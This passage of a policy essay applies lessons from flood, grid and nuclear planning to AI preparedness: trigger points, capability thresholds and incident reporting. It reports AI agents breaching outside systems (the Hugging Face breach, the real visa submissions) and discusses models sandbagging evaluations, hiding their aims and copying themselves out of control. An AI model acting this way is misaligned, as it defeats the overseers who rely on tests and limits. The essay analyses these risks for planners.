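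A full simulation would need a model of how AI catastrophes unfold. For a cyberattack on hospitals, planners could build one from records of outages, staffing and supplies. For loss of control, they would have to assume how the AI system behaves and whether people could stop it, and experts disagree about both. Running the simulation thousands of times would show what follows from those assumptions, but not whether they are true. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes shared software that policy groups could use to test their plans, but notes that groups using the same model might make the same mistakes.

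Time is another obstacle. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), developing the range of proposals for the river took two and a half years. An AI plan that took as long could be out of date before anyone approved it. It might be more practical to test the plan against only a few dozen scenarios and search often for conditions that would make it fail. Forecasts can help define those scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts this way rather than optimising a plan around a single estimate.

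### Resilience as common ground

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control. Others expect uncontrollable superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think probability estimates can settle the dispute. They therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. People who disagree about AI's future could support such policies.

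Their overall recommendation is *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Useful measures include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Jackson (2026) also defends resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, but as part of a strategy for national competition, which suggests that resilience has broad appeal.

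The main reply is that resilience fails if a catastrophe permits no recovery. Backups and emergency teams are no use if nobody survives to use them, or if people have permanently lost control. Resilience can still be worth paying for. Suppose a set of measures costs 15 units and prevents 700 units of damage in a recoverable catastrophe, but none in an unrecoverable one. The measures are worth their cost if the chance of a recoverable catastrophe exceeds 15/700, or about 2.1%, however likely an unrecoverable one is. Someone who fears extinction can therefore support these measures and still demand separate ones to prevent extinction.

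Resilience helps more against an irrecoverable catastrophe if smaller failures come first and people learn from them. The four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems were small failures of this kind, but Anthropic took months to find one of them. People would have no chance to learn this way from a system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it.

The two sides disagree about some measures that increase resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor support competition and openly available models, partly because they let many people build defences, but they recognise that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Such policies work well only if AI remains a fairly ordinary technology. Incident reporting and government expertise would be useful either way, so planners can fund them before the dispute is settled.

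## Committing in stages and setting trigger points

Planners can fund incident reporting while experts still disagree about AI. But a halt to deployment costs too much to start on weak evidence, and may take too long to organise if planners wait for strong evidence. One answer is to take the cheap steps now, prepare for the expensive ones, and decide in advance which signs would trigger them. London's flood planners have worked this way since 2012 and have fully revised their plan once.

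### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a line of steel gates in east London that closes the river when a storm pushes the North Sea towards the city. It was built in response to the flood of 1953, which also led to the modern Dutch dike standards. Planning and building it took about 30 years, and engineers expected it to last until 2030. GIZ (2024), the German development agency, estimates that another major change to the defences would have a lead time of 20 to 30 years. Because of this long lead time, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began work on a new plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in the early 2000s.

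For their main calculations, the planners assumed that extreme water levels would rise by 90 cm by 2100. They also wanted an extreme scenario, because the climate models of the time left out important processes such as the loss of ice sheets. The first figure, based on expert judgement, was 4.2 metres. Scientists lowered it to 2.7 metres after new modelling of sea levels and storm surges and a closer look at evidence from past climates.

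Under the worst-case rule, London would have had to prepare for the 4.2 metres by building a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships. With the lower figure, London was unlikely to need one this century, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk. But the planners had not committed to either figure. They had drawn up four routes through the century, all of which began with maintaining and raising the existing walls. The routes differed only after the water had risen by more than 50 cm, so the revision did not change what London should build first.

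Planners call this method *adaptive pathways*. They work out how much change each measure can withstand and which measures could follow when it reaches that limit. On one of the London routes, engineers would build higher walls along parts of the estuary at a rise of 20–30 cm. At 60–70 cm, operators would turn the barrier's gates further than usual so that they stand higher, and at 80–90 cm engineers would improve the barrier itself. That route can handle a rise of about 2.3 metres. If the water rose faster than expected, planners could switch to a route that ends in a barrage.

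The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current sequence:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some walls downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm; choose what will upgrade or replace the barrier |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have the upgraded or new barrier working; raise downstream walls by another 100–150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream walls by another 50 cm |
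| 2120 | Have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates working |

Four of the seven options for the 2070 step have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. The agency wants rights to the land for all of them until it chooses. Some of those rights will go unused, but without them the agency could lose an option before deciding whether it was needed.

### Working back from the lead time

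Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how the planners decide when to act. They choose an indicator, such as sea level, and find the threshold at which London needs a new measure. They then forecast when the indicator will reach that threshold and count backwards:

latest date to decide = date the indicator reaches the threshold − lead time − margin for error.

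Suppose engineers must replace a barrier before the sea rises another 40 cm, and the work takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, it will rise that far in 80 years, so the decision is due in 50. If it rises 10 mm a year, it will take 40 years, so the decision is due in 10. Doubling the rate cuts the time left to decide by four fifths, because the work still takes 30 years.

The planners chose ten indicators to watch. Besides sea level, storm surges and river flows, they included the condition of the defences, the barrier's chance of failing, the accuracy of flood forecasts and the amount of building on the floodplain. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten.

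Ramsbottom and Reeder warn that a change may not show up in the measurements until it is too late to respond. They advise planners to stay in close contact with the scientists who make forecasts, and sometimes to start design work early to shorten the lead time.

### What the reviews changed

The plan's 10-year monitoring review, in 2021, found that the sea in the estuary was rising faster than before. It could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 under a higher scenario, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency then moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. It had originally favoured two options for the barrier, but kept all the options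 open because their costs and benefits had moved closer together.

Some of these changes had little to do with the sea. The agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work instead of 5, and it moved the barrier decision partly to leave enough time for approvals. In 2008, planners assumed that the barrier's gates could close 70 times a year and remain reliable. The agency now wants to keep the average at 50 or below, because crews need time for maintenance. A lower limit brings the decision forward even if the sea rises as expected.

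London may already have missed the date for deciding to replace the Thames Barrier. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than anticipated. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes the full 30 years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030.

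The wear on the gates gave an earlier warning of this, which sea-level forecasts alone would not have revealed. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a projected rise around Britain of only 0.4–0.6 metres by 2100. The extreme scenario in *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* exceeds 1 metre by 2100 and 4 metres by 2150, so most of its rise comes after the plan ends.

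It is too soon to call the plan a success because nobody has yet had to make its most expensive decision. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote a finding that researchers had done very little to evaluate how useful adaptive pathways are in practice.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

Ramsbottom and Reeder suggest building a new wall on foundations strong enough to support a higher one later. An invented example shows when the stronger foundations are worth paying for. A high wall costs 100 units and copes with any rise in sea level. A low wall costs 60, but if the sea rises fast, the owner must spend another 110 to rebuild it. A low wall on stronger foundations costs 70, and raising it later costs another 50.

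| Option (invented costs) | Slow rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Low wall | 60 | 170 | 70 |
| Low wall on stronger foundations | 70 | 120 | 20 |

The wall on stronger foundations is never the cheapest in hindsight, but it has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected cost if the chance of a fast rise is between about 17% and 60%. Below that range the ordinary low wall is cheaper on average, and above it the high wall is. The high wall is the choice under the worst-case rule.

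The extra 10 units buy the right to raise the wall cheaply later, without any obligation to do so. Economists call the value of this right its *option value*. If the chance of a fast rise is 30%, and the stronger foundations would save 60 units in that case, they save 18 units on average and cost 10. Delaying also helps if money earns interest. At 3% a year, about 28 units set aside today will cover a bill of 50 units in 20 years.

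Keeping an option open is useful only if the planner expects to learn more before choosing and a wrong choice would be hard to undo. Both too much and too little precaution can be hard to undo. An owner cannot recover money spent on an unnecessarily high flood wall, or undo a flood that a higher wall would have stopped. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files someone needs to run a copy, cannot recall them. A halt to deployment is easier to reverse, but some of its harms can be permanent, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment that AI would have found.

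### When it is safe to wait

These sums depend on the owner seeing the fast rise coming in time. Suppose a late start leads to a flood that does 200 units of damage. With a 30% chance of a fast rise, the wall on stronger foundations is then cheaper on average than the high wall only if the warning fails less than one time in four. If the warning always fails, the stronger foundations are not the best choice at any probability of a fast rise.

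A planner should therefore wait only if three conditions hold:

1. Someone can observe the sign.
2. The sign will appear before the danger by more than the lead time.
3. Someone with the necessary authority and money is bound to act on it.

The Thames plan meets the first condition well, since anyone can count barrier closures. It met the second comfortably in 2012 but meets it less comfortably now. Its main weakness is the third, because the Environment Agency sets the deadlines but relies on councils and landowners to meet many of them. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates the cost at £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, about 50% more than in 2012, and PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that it is unclear who will pay.

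### Delaying a technology that may do permanent harm

Besides postponing a safety measure, a government could postpone the dangerous technology itself. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine that choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but might cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot return to the old technology and continue to suffer damage. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident people can be that the technology is safe. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

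Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. As a simplified example, suppose an industry that cannot switch back suffers 1 unit of damage in the first year, and the interest rate is 5%. The total damage is worth 25 units today if it grows by 1% a year, and 50 if it grows by 3%. Faster improvement therefore doubles the possible loss from adopting a year early but barely changes the gain from that first year.

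Companies that pay for only part of the damage their AI causes will adopt it too quickly. A single rule for all industries would help but usually not be enough to correct this, so a government has reason to allow AI earlier in industries where mistakes are small and reversible.

Two assumptions limit how well the result applies to AI. Each year without a disaster makes people in the model more confident, but a safe year with one AI system is weak evidence about its successor. The model also describes a single economy, whereas a real country that waited might fall behind a less careful rival.

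### Capability thresholds as trigger points

AI developers use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic applied precautionary safeguards in May 2025 in response to one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) comes closest to the Thames method because it sets an alert level for its tests, meant to flag that a model may reach a threshold before the next round of testing.

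OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how much the choice of indicator matters. A model reaches the framework's highest threshold for self-improvement if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, or if it meets a lagging indicator based on the speed of progress. To meet the lagging indicator, the model must produce an improvement as large as a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. This is easier to verify, but three months at that pace would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, so much of the lead time might be gone by the time OpenAI could confirm it.

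Outsiders can rarely check such signs of how fast an AI company's research is moving, although Londoners can find out how often their barrier closes. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the danger from automated AI research was low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

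Capability thresholds also do poorly on the third condition. Developers write their own thresholds, judge when a model has reached them, and can revise them later. The Environment Agency can also change its deadlines, but it has no financial incentive to miss them.

### Observed and expected acceleration in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and attributed most of the change to AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

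Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability was 24 months away at the old pace and the safeguards against it take 9 months to build. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the time left to decide changes a great deal:

| Pace of progress (invented example) | Months until the ability arrives | Months left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 | 15 |
| 1.3 times | About 18 | About 9 |
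| 2 times | 12 | 3 |
| 3 times | 8 | Already a month late |

A developer that waited to measure the pace precisely before acting could use up all the time it had left. Acting on a forecast avoids this. It also let Anthropic act before settling whether its current models had already caused enough acceleration to count. The example may exaggerate the urgency, though, because METR measured well-specified tasks, and a dangerous ability might depend on skills that are improving more slowly.

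The disadvantage is that it is harder to hold a developer to a forecast. If Anthropic had said it expected no such acceleration, outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong at the time. A developer that relies on forecasts should therefore publish them with dates and probabilities, and have an evaluator with access to internal data make separate forecasts.

Forecasts also cause more false alarms, which matter most when the response is expensive. In the original table of losses, suppose the planner runs the targeted programme and halts deployment only if a warning appears. The halt adds 300 units to the cost, but in a catastrophe it reduces the total loss from 600 units to 510, a saving of 90. If the chance of catastrophe is 3% and the chance of a serious incident is 5%, halting on the warning is worthwhile only if false alarms occur in fewer than about 1% of quiet futures, even if the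 warning never misses a catastrophe. A response that costs 3 units and saves 30 in a catastrophe would be worthwhile with false alarms in up to about a third of quiet futures.

A planner can therefore require different levels of evidence for different responses to the same danger. A forecast might be enough to start designing safeguards, hiring staff and rehearsing a shutdown, while a long halt would need stronger evidence. The Environment Agency does something similar when it secures land decades before it orders a barrier.

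### When the trigger comes too late

Fast progress can make a trigger come too late even if every test is accurate. If developers test a model every six months and progress doubles in speed, what used to be a year's progress happens between tests. Developers can test more often or act at a lower score. They can also shorten the lead time by building safeguards before they need them, just as early design work would help on the Thames.

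A model that recognises a test and deliberately does worse creates a different problem, because its score understates its ability. Suppose a model's ability rises by 4 points a month, it becomes dangerous at 80, and safeguards take 5 months to put in place, so the developer should start on them at 60. If the model hides 10 points of its ability, it scores 60 when its true level is 70, which leaves only two and a half months. If more capable models hide more, the score might stop rising and never reach the trigger, however often the developer tests.

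Developers can reduce the problem by also watching signs other than test results, such as how quickly research is moving, how much of it AI does and what goes wrong in ordinary use. These signs are less precise, and they might give no warning of a model that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped. If the safeguards against a danger take longer to build than any reliable warning would allow, the planner has to decide whether to build them now.

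## Telling over-preparation from neglect

It is often hard to tell, even years later, whether building a safeguard before any warning appeared was prudent or wasteful. Official inquiries have examined cases of both over-preparation and neglect. Two Australian states spent too much on reliable electricity, while the owners of a Japanese nuclear plant and of many Texas power stations did too little about dangers they knew of.

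### Electricity networks in New South Wales and Queensland

In 2004, storms and extreme heat caused long power cuts in Queensland, and Sydney had a few short but highly publicised ones. Both state governments responded with stricter reliability standards in 2005. According to the *Review of Distribution Reliability Outcomes and Standards* (2012) by the AEMC, which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, New South Wales required the main lines and substations serving central Sydney to keep working without interruption if one component failed, and to restore power within an hour if two did. This requirement, which engineers call an N-2 standard, applied however unlikely the failures were.

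*Down to the wire*, a think-tank report (Wood, Blowers and Griffiths 2018), estimates that up to A$20 billion of network investment was excessive, A$18.5 billion of it in New South Wales and Queensland. Customers in those two states and Tasmania were paying A$100–400 a year more than they should. In return, customers in New South Wales and Queensland lost power for an average of 45 fewer minutes in 2016 than in 2006. The report values that improvement at A$370 million a year, while customers were paying A$1.3 billion a year for the excess investment.

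The gap depends heavily on the value placed on reliability. The calculation used a national average of A$34 per kilowatt-hour, but the AEMC's survey in New South Wales found about A$95. At that price, the 45 minutes would be worth about A$1 billion, much closer to the cost. The higher figure is probably too generous, because it comes from a survey about power cuts at the worst possible time. But ten years of ordinary power cuts are weak evidence about the rare, very large blackouts that an N-2 standard is meant to prevent.

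The standards were also only one cause of the spending. Regulators approved about A$6.4 billion specifically for reliability, roughly a third of the excess in the two states. Public ownership, generous returns on investment and mistaken demand forecasts contributed. Victoria, which used probabilistic planning for its transmission network, had little excess. But its networks were also privately owned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the standards.

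Even so, official inquiries agreed that the standards were too strict. The Productivity Commission, the national government's economic advisory body, found them "mostly too high" in *Electricity Network Regulatory Frameworks* (2013). It cited a proposed project in New South Wales that made sense only if customers valued electricity at A$9 million per megawatt-hour, about 150 times what they would pay. In Queensland, the Interdepartmental Committee on Electricity Sector Reform's *Report to Government* (2013) cited an expert panel's finding that the rules required too much spare equipment. The competition regulator later listed the standards among the main causes of over-investment, according to the law firm Allens' *ACCC's plan to lower network costs for consumers* (2018).

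By the time of these inquiries, it was too late to recover most of the money. The AEMC estimated what New South Wales would gain or lose by changing its standards from 2014:

| Change in standards | Average household bill in 2028/29 | Power cuts in 2028/29 | Network spending over 15 years | Cost of power cuts over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reduction | A$3 lower | 2 minutes longer | A$275 million lower | A$47 million higher |
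| Large reduction | A$12 lower | 13 minutes longer | A$1,049 million lower | A$404 million higher |
| Extreme reduction | A$15 lower | 15 minutes longer | A$1,321 million lower | A$516 million higher |
| Improvement | A$11 higher | 4 minutes shorter | A$1,011 million higher | A$306 million lower |

Every reduction was worthwhile, even at the high value for reliability, but the savings for each household were tiny. Customers would go on paying for up to 50 years for equipment already in place.

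In Queensland, at least, the government had been responding to a real problem. A 2004 review found that the company supplying the state's cities had invested too little and that reliability was suffering. Queensland therefore went from neglect to over-preparation within a decade.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and disabled most of its emergency power. Three reactors melted down. In 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported that about 150,000 people had to evacuate. In 2016, the government put the cost of the accident at ¥21.5 trillion.

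The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of a wave that reached the area from Chile in 1960. In 2002, it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The ground around the damaged reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

Also in 2002, a government research body estimated a 20% chance of a major tsunami-causing earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the ocean trench off Japan's east coast, and about a 6% chance for any particular stretch. TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to Fukushima in 2008 and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Managers asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further and did not build new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the nuclear regulator the 15.7-metre figure four days before the disaster.

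The parliamentary commission called the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO feared new safety rules would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits, and that regulators let the company delay.

In TEPCO's defense, experts disputed the forecast, and the government's disaster planners had not adopted it for this stretch of coast. Japan's Supreme Court concluded in 2022 that a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have kept out the real one, which came from a much larger earthquake. But TEPCO could also have installed watertight doors and put backup power on higher ground.

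A break-even calculation helps to judge the decision without hindsight. Suppose a package of defences cost ¥100 billion and had an even chance of preventing a meltdown that would cost ¥21.5 trillion. The package would break even at a probability of about 0.9% over the plant's remaining life. If planners in 2008 had expected only a fifth of that damage, the break-even probability would have been about 4.7%, still below the official 6%. The disputed forecast therefore justified at least the cheaper measures while the experts continued their study.

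### The Texas power failure of 2021

Texas had even clearer warnings. In February 2011, cold weather disabled power stations and led to blackouts for 3.2 million customers of the state's main grid. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and of NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated and recommended that power companies protect their equipment against freezing. They noted that the state had given similar advice after a freeze in 1989. Neither Texas nor the federal authorities required this protection.

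A colder and longer freeze came in February 2021. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), by staff of the same two organisations, reports that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Freezing equipment was the largest cause of power-station failures, followed by problems with fuel. In 81% of the failures from freezing, the temperature was above the minimum that the unit's owner said it could withstand. So even where companies had a written standard, their equipment often failed to meet it.

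One of the omissions would have cost almost nothing to fix. Many gas facilities had not registered as essential users of electricity, so grid companies cut off their power, which reduced the supply of gas to power stations.

The Texas health department counted 246 deaths from the freeze. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80–130 billion. Even if a freeze that severe happened only once a century, a loss of $80 billion would average $800 million a year. Measures that prevented half of that loss would be worth up to $400 million a year, before counting the deaths.

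### Why planners make these errors

Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC, many residents took precautions out of proportion to the danger. Some of these, such as driving further than usual, probably increased their risk. Central Sydney's N-2 standard built the same habit into law. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat an unlikely disaster as impossible, as TEPCO in effect did.

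Planners also rely too much on recent events. The Australian standards followed one bad year. The New South Wales energy minister at the time later recalled receiving "significant anecdotal evidence" of more frequent power cuts. The Texas grid operator based its extreme scenario for the winter of 2020/21 on the 2011 freeze and put peak demand at about 67 gigawatts. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported that demand in February 2021 would have reached about 77 gigawatts if there had been enough power. A recent disaster can therefore lead planners to overspend on preparing for a repeat and still leave them unprepared for anything worse.

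Blame often falls on only one kind of error. Voters notice a blackout, but the Productivity Commission found that most customers did not know how much they were paying for reliability. Australian ministers, much like Britain's grid operator, therefore had a reason to demand too much of it. Inside a company, the person who raises the alarm may get the blame instead. Price describes how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded the next day. Price suggests that resenting people who give unwelcome advice is a danger sign.

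It is also easier to make an expensive mistake when someone else bears the consequences. The governments of New South Wales and Queensland set the standards and owned the networks, so they earned more as the networks grew, while customers paid the bills. In Texas, power companies would have had to pay to protect their equipment, but households suffered most of the harm when the companies didn't. The companies had some incentive to prepare, because a frozen power station could not sell electricity when the price rose to $9,000 per megawatt-hour during the crisis, but it was not enough for such a rare event.

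Finally, experts may present one scenario as the forecast. TEPCO's estimate of 5.7 metres came from one method, but the company treated it as the highest possible tsunami. Australian electricity networks planned for growth in peak demand that never came. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity distributors 2011-13 performance report* (2015), demand was about 5% lower than forecast in those years. Some companies cut their building plans as expectations fell, but others carried on. A range would have made it easier to ask what would happen under each plan if the forecast proved wrong.

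### What a quiet outcome can prove

Many computer programs written in the twentieth century stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily to find and fix these programs. A US Senate committee put the American cost at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the work prevented a disaster or was largely unnecessary.

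There is good evidence that the danger was real. Engineers who set computers' clocks forward found programs that failed, and some faults they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was wasteful. Countries that prepared much less, and many small businesses and schools, also had few serious problems. For many systems, it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed. One reply is that these countries and organisations depended less on old, custom software and benefited from fixes that software companies had made for other customers. The comparison still suggests that the money was better spent on banks' old systems than on office equipment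 that people could have repaired in a day, so it makes sense to judge the $100 billion by what it was spent on rather than as a whole.

Waiting for more quiet years rarely settles such a dispute. Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and supporters of a programme say it has cut this to 0.2%. The probability of ten quiet years in a row is about 98% if they are right and 82% if the programme does nothing, so a quiet decade raises the odds that the programme works by a factor of only 1.2. It also slightly strengthens the case that the programme was needless, because a quiet decade was certain if the danger never existed.

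A disaster doesn't prove neglect either. In the table of losses, the targeted programme breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is about 1.7%. A planner with good evidence that the probability is 0.5% is right to choose basic monitoring, but a catastrophe will still follow one in 200 such decisions on average. Whether the planner was negligent depends on what they knew, what the available measures cost, and how easily they could have learned more.

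Planners can often get better evidence without waiting for a disaster. They can test the measure, study near misses, and compare places that prepared with similar places that did not. An AI developer, for example, could count how many real attempts at misuse its safeguards stopped.

### Four checks for any plan

These cases suggest four questions to ask before approving a plan, or before rejecting one:

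1. What evidence would cut the budget?
2. What evidence would raise it?
3. Who pays if the plan does too much, and who pays if it does too little?
4. What harm could the precaution itself do?

The planner should answer the first two questions in advance and name specific findings. The first had no answer under Central Sydney's standard, which could not be relaxed however rare failures were shown to be. TEPCO had no good answer to the second, because it asked for more research without deciding what result would make it build something or what to do in the meantime. An AI planner might agree to spend less on monitoring if outside testers repeatedly failed to make a model evade its controls, and to spend more if they succeeded.

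The planner can use the third question to identify whose estimates need an independent check. People tend to play down a danger if they would have to pay for the precaution, and to exaggerate it if they would be blamed for a disaster.

The fourth question also requires estimates. Sunstein discusses an American proposal to reduce arsenic in drinking water at a cost of more than $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. Some economists estimate that regulation causes one death for every $15 million spent, because it lowers people's incomes. If that disputed figure is right, the proposal would have caused about 13 deaths a year, more than the six it might have prevented on the low estimate. Preparation can also cause accidents directly. In 1999, a test for the year-2000 problem at a treatment plant in Los Angeles spilled millions of gallons of sewage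 into a park.

### A warning and a dismissal from 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Many leading AI scientists signed it. Three months later, in the editorial that Price criticises, *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and urged people to discuss the harm AI was already doing.

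| Check | Open letter | *Nature* editorial |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for doing less | Safety rules that make AI systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | None needed, since it already rejected the concern |
| Evidence for doing more | None specified | None specified |
| Who pays for each error | Described the danger to society, but not who would lose from a delay | Said that talk of doom helps technology companies, but not who would suffer if the danger was real |
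| Harm from its own advice | Wanted all the main developers to take part, but did not estimate the cost of delay | Did not consider that ignoring the danger might leave people unprepared |

The letter does slightly better on the first check because it described a condition for resuming. But "beyond a reasonable doubt" is such a strict standard that a six-month pause could have become permanent. The editors were right that attention is limited and that companies may benefit from making their products sound powerful. That motive is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

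Price, who puts the heavier burden of proof on the editors, compares the dispute with decisions in medicine and law. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. The comparison supports the letter's signatories on investigating the danger, but the pause meant giving up more than an investigation would, so it needed an estimate of what would be lost.

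Developers did not pause, and no AI catastrophe followed in the next six months. That does little to settle who was right, because the signatories had not predicted a catastrophe within that time and the editors had not said what would change their minds. The signatories could have made their position easier to check by listing the test results that would end the pause, and the editors could have done the same by naming a finding that would make the danger worth discussing, such as a model that hid its abilities from its developers.

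## Assembling an AI preparedness plan

By 2026, planners had real incidents to learn from. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Governments have since begun to write emergency plans for such failures. A new plan should start from those and fill the gaps.

### What governments have in place

American arrangements are recent and mostly voluntary. The White House issued an executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise the president. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s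 AI task force gets to work* that the task force has commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

In October, Anthropic also told the government that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. But its statement named no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

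Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, defends this approach in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) by arguing that rigid laws could quickly become obsolete. That is a good reason to review the rules often, but a weak reason to leave them without penalties.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, offers more practical help to companies that train or test AI agents. Its ten voluntary practices include limiting what agents can reach, building ways to stop them quickly, running drills, and checking containment before restarting. The agencies also define a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, and a *near-miss*, which could easily have become one. These definitions would help organisations compare reports, but the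 agencies list severity scores as future work.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) works with the companies that run power, water and other essential services, but the White House has left CISA out when publicly discussing its AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026) that the task force could struggle to work with those companies as a result (*As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*).

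California and the EU require developers to report some serious incidents, and the Hugging Face breach was an early test of both systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation, so other developers had no guarantee of learning what went wrong.

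In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, including one that involves AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries have also published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully, which CISA (2026) announced in May. That guidance may prevent some incidents, but planners still need to decide who would do what after one.

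### What developers have planned for

Developers' own safety policies have a similar gap. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models and withholding unsafe ones, and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed. For example, the policies include no clear plan for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, a situation in which everyone would be unsure how serious the danger was.

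Even very reliable prevention can fail if enough people or systems try to get past it. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves most of the effort against existential risk, but expects extra money to achieve more if some of it goes to response.

The gap could also spread into law. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) find that rules in China, Europe and US states are converging on the use of policies like these.

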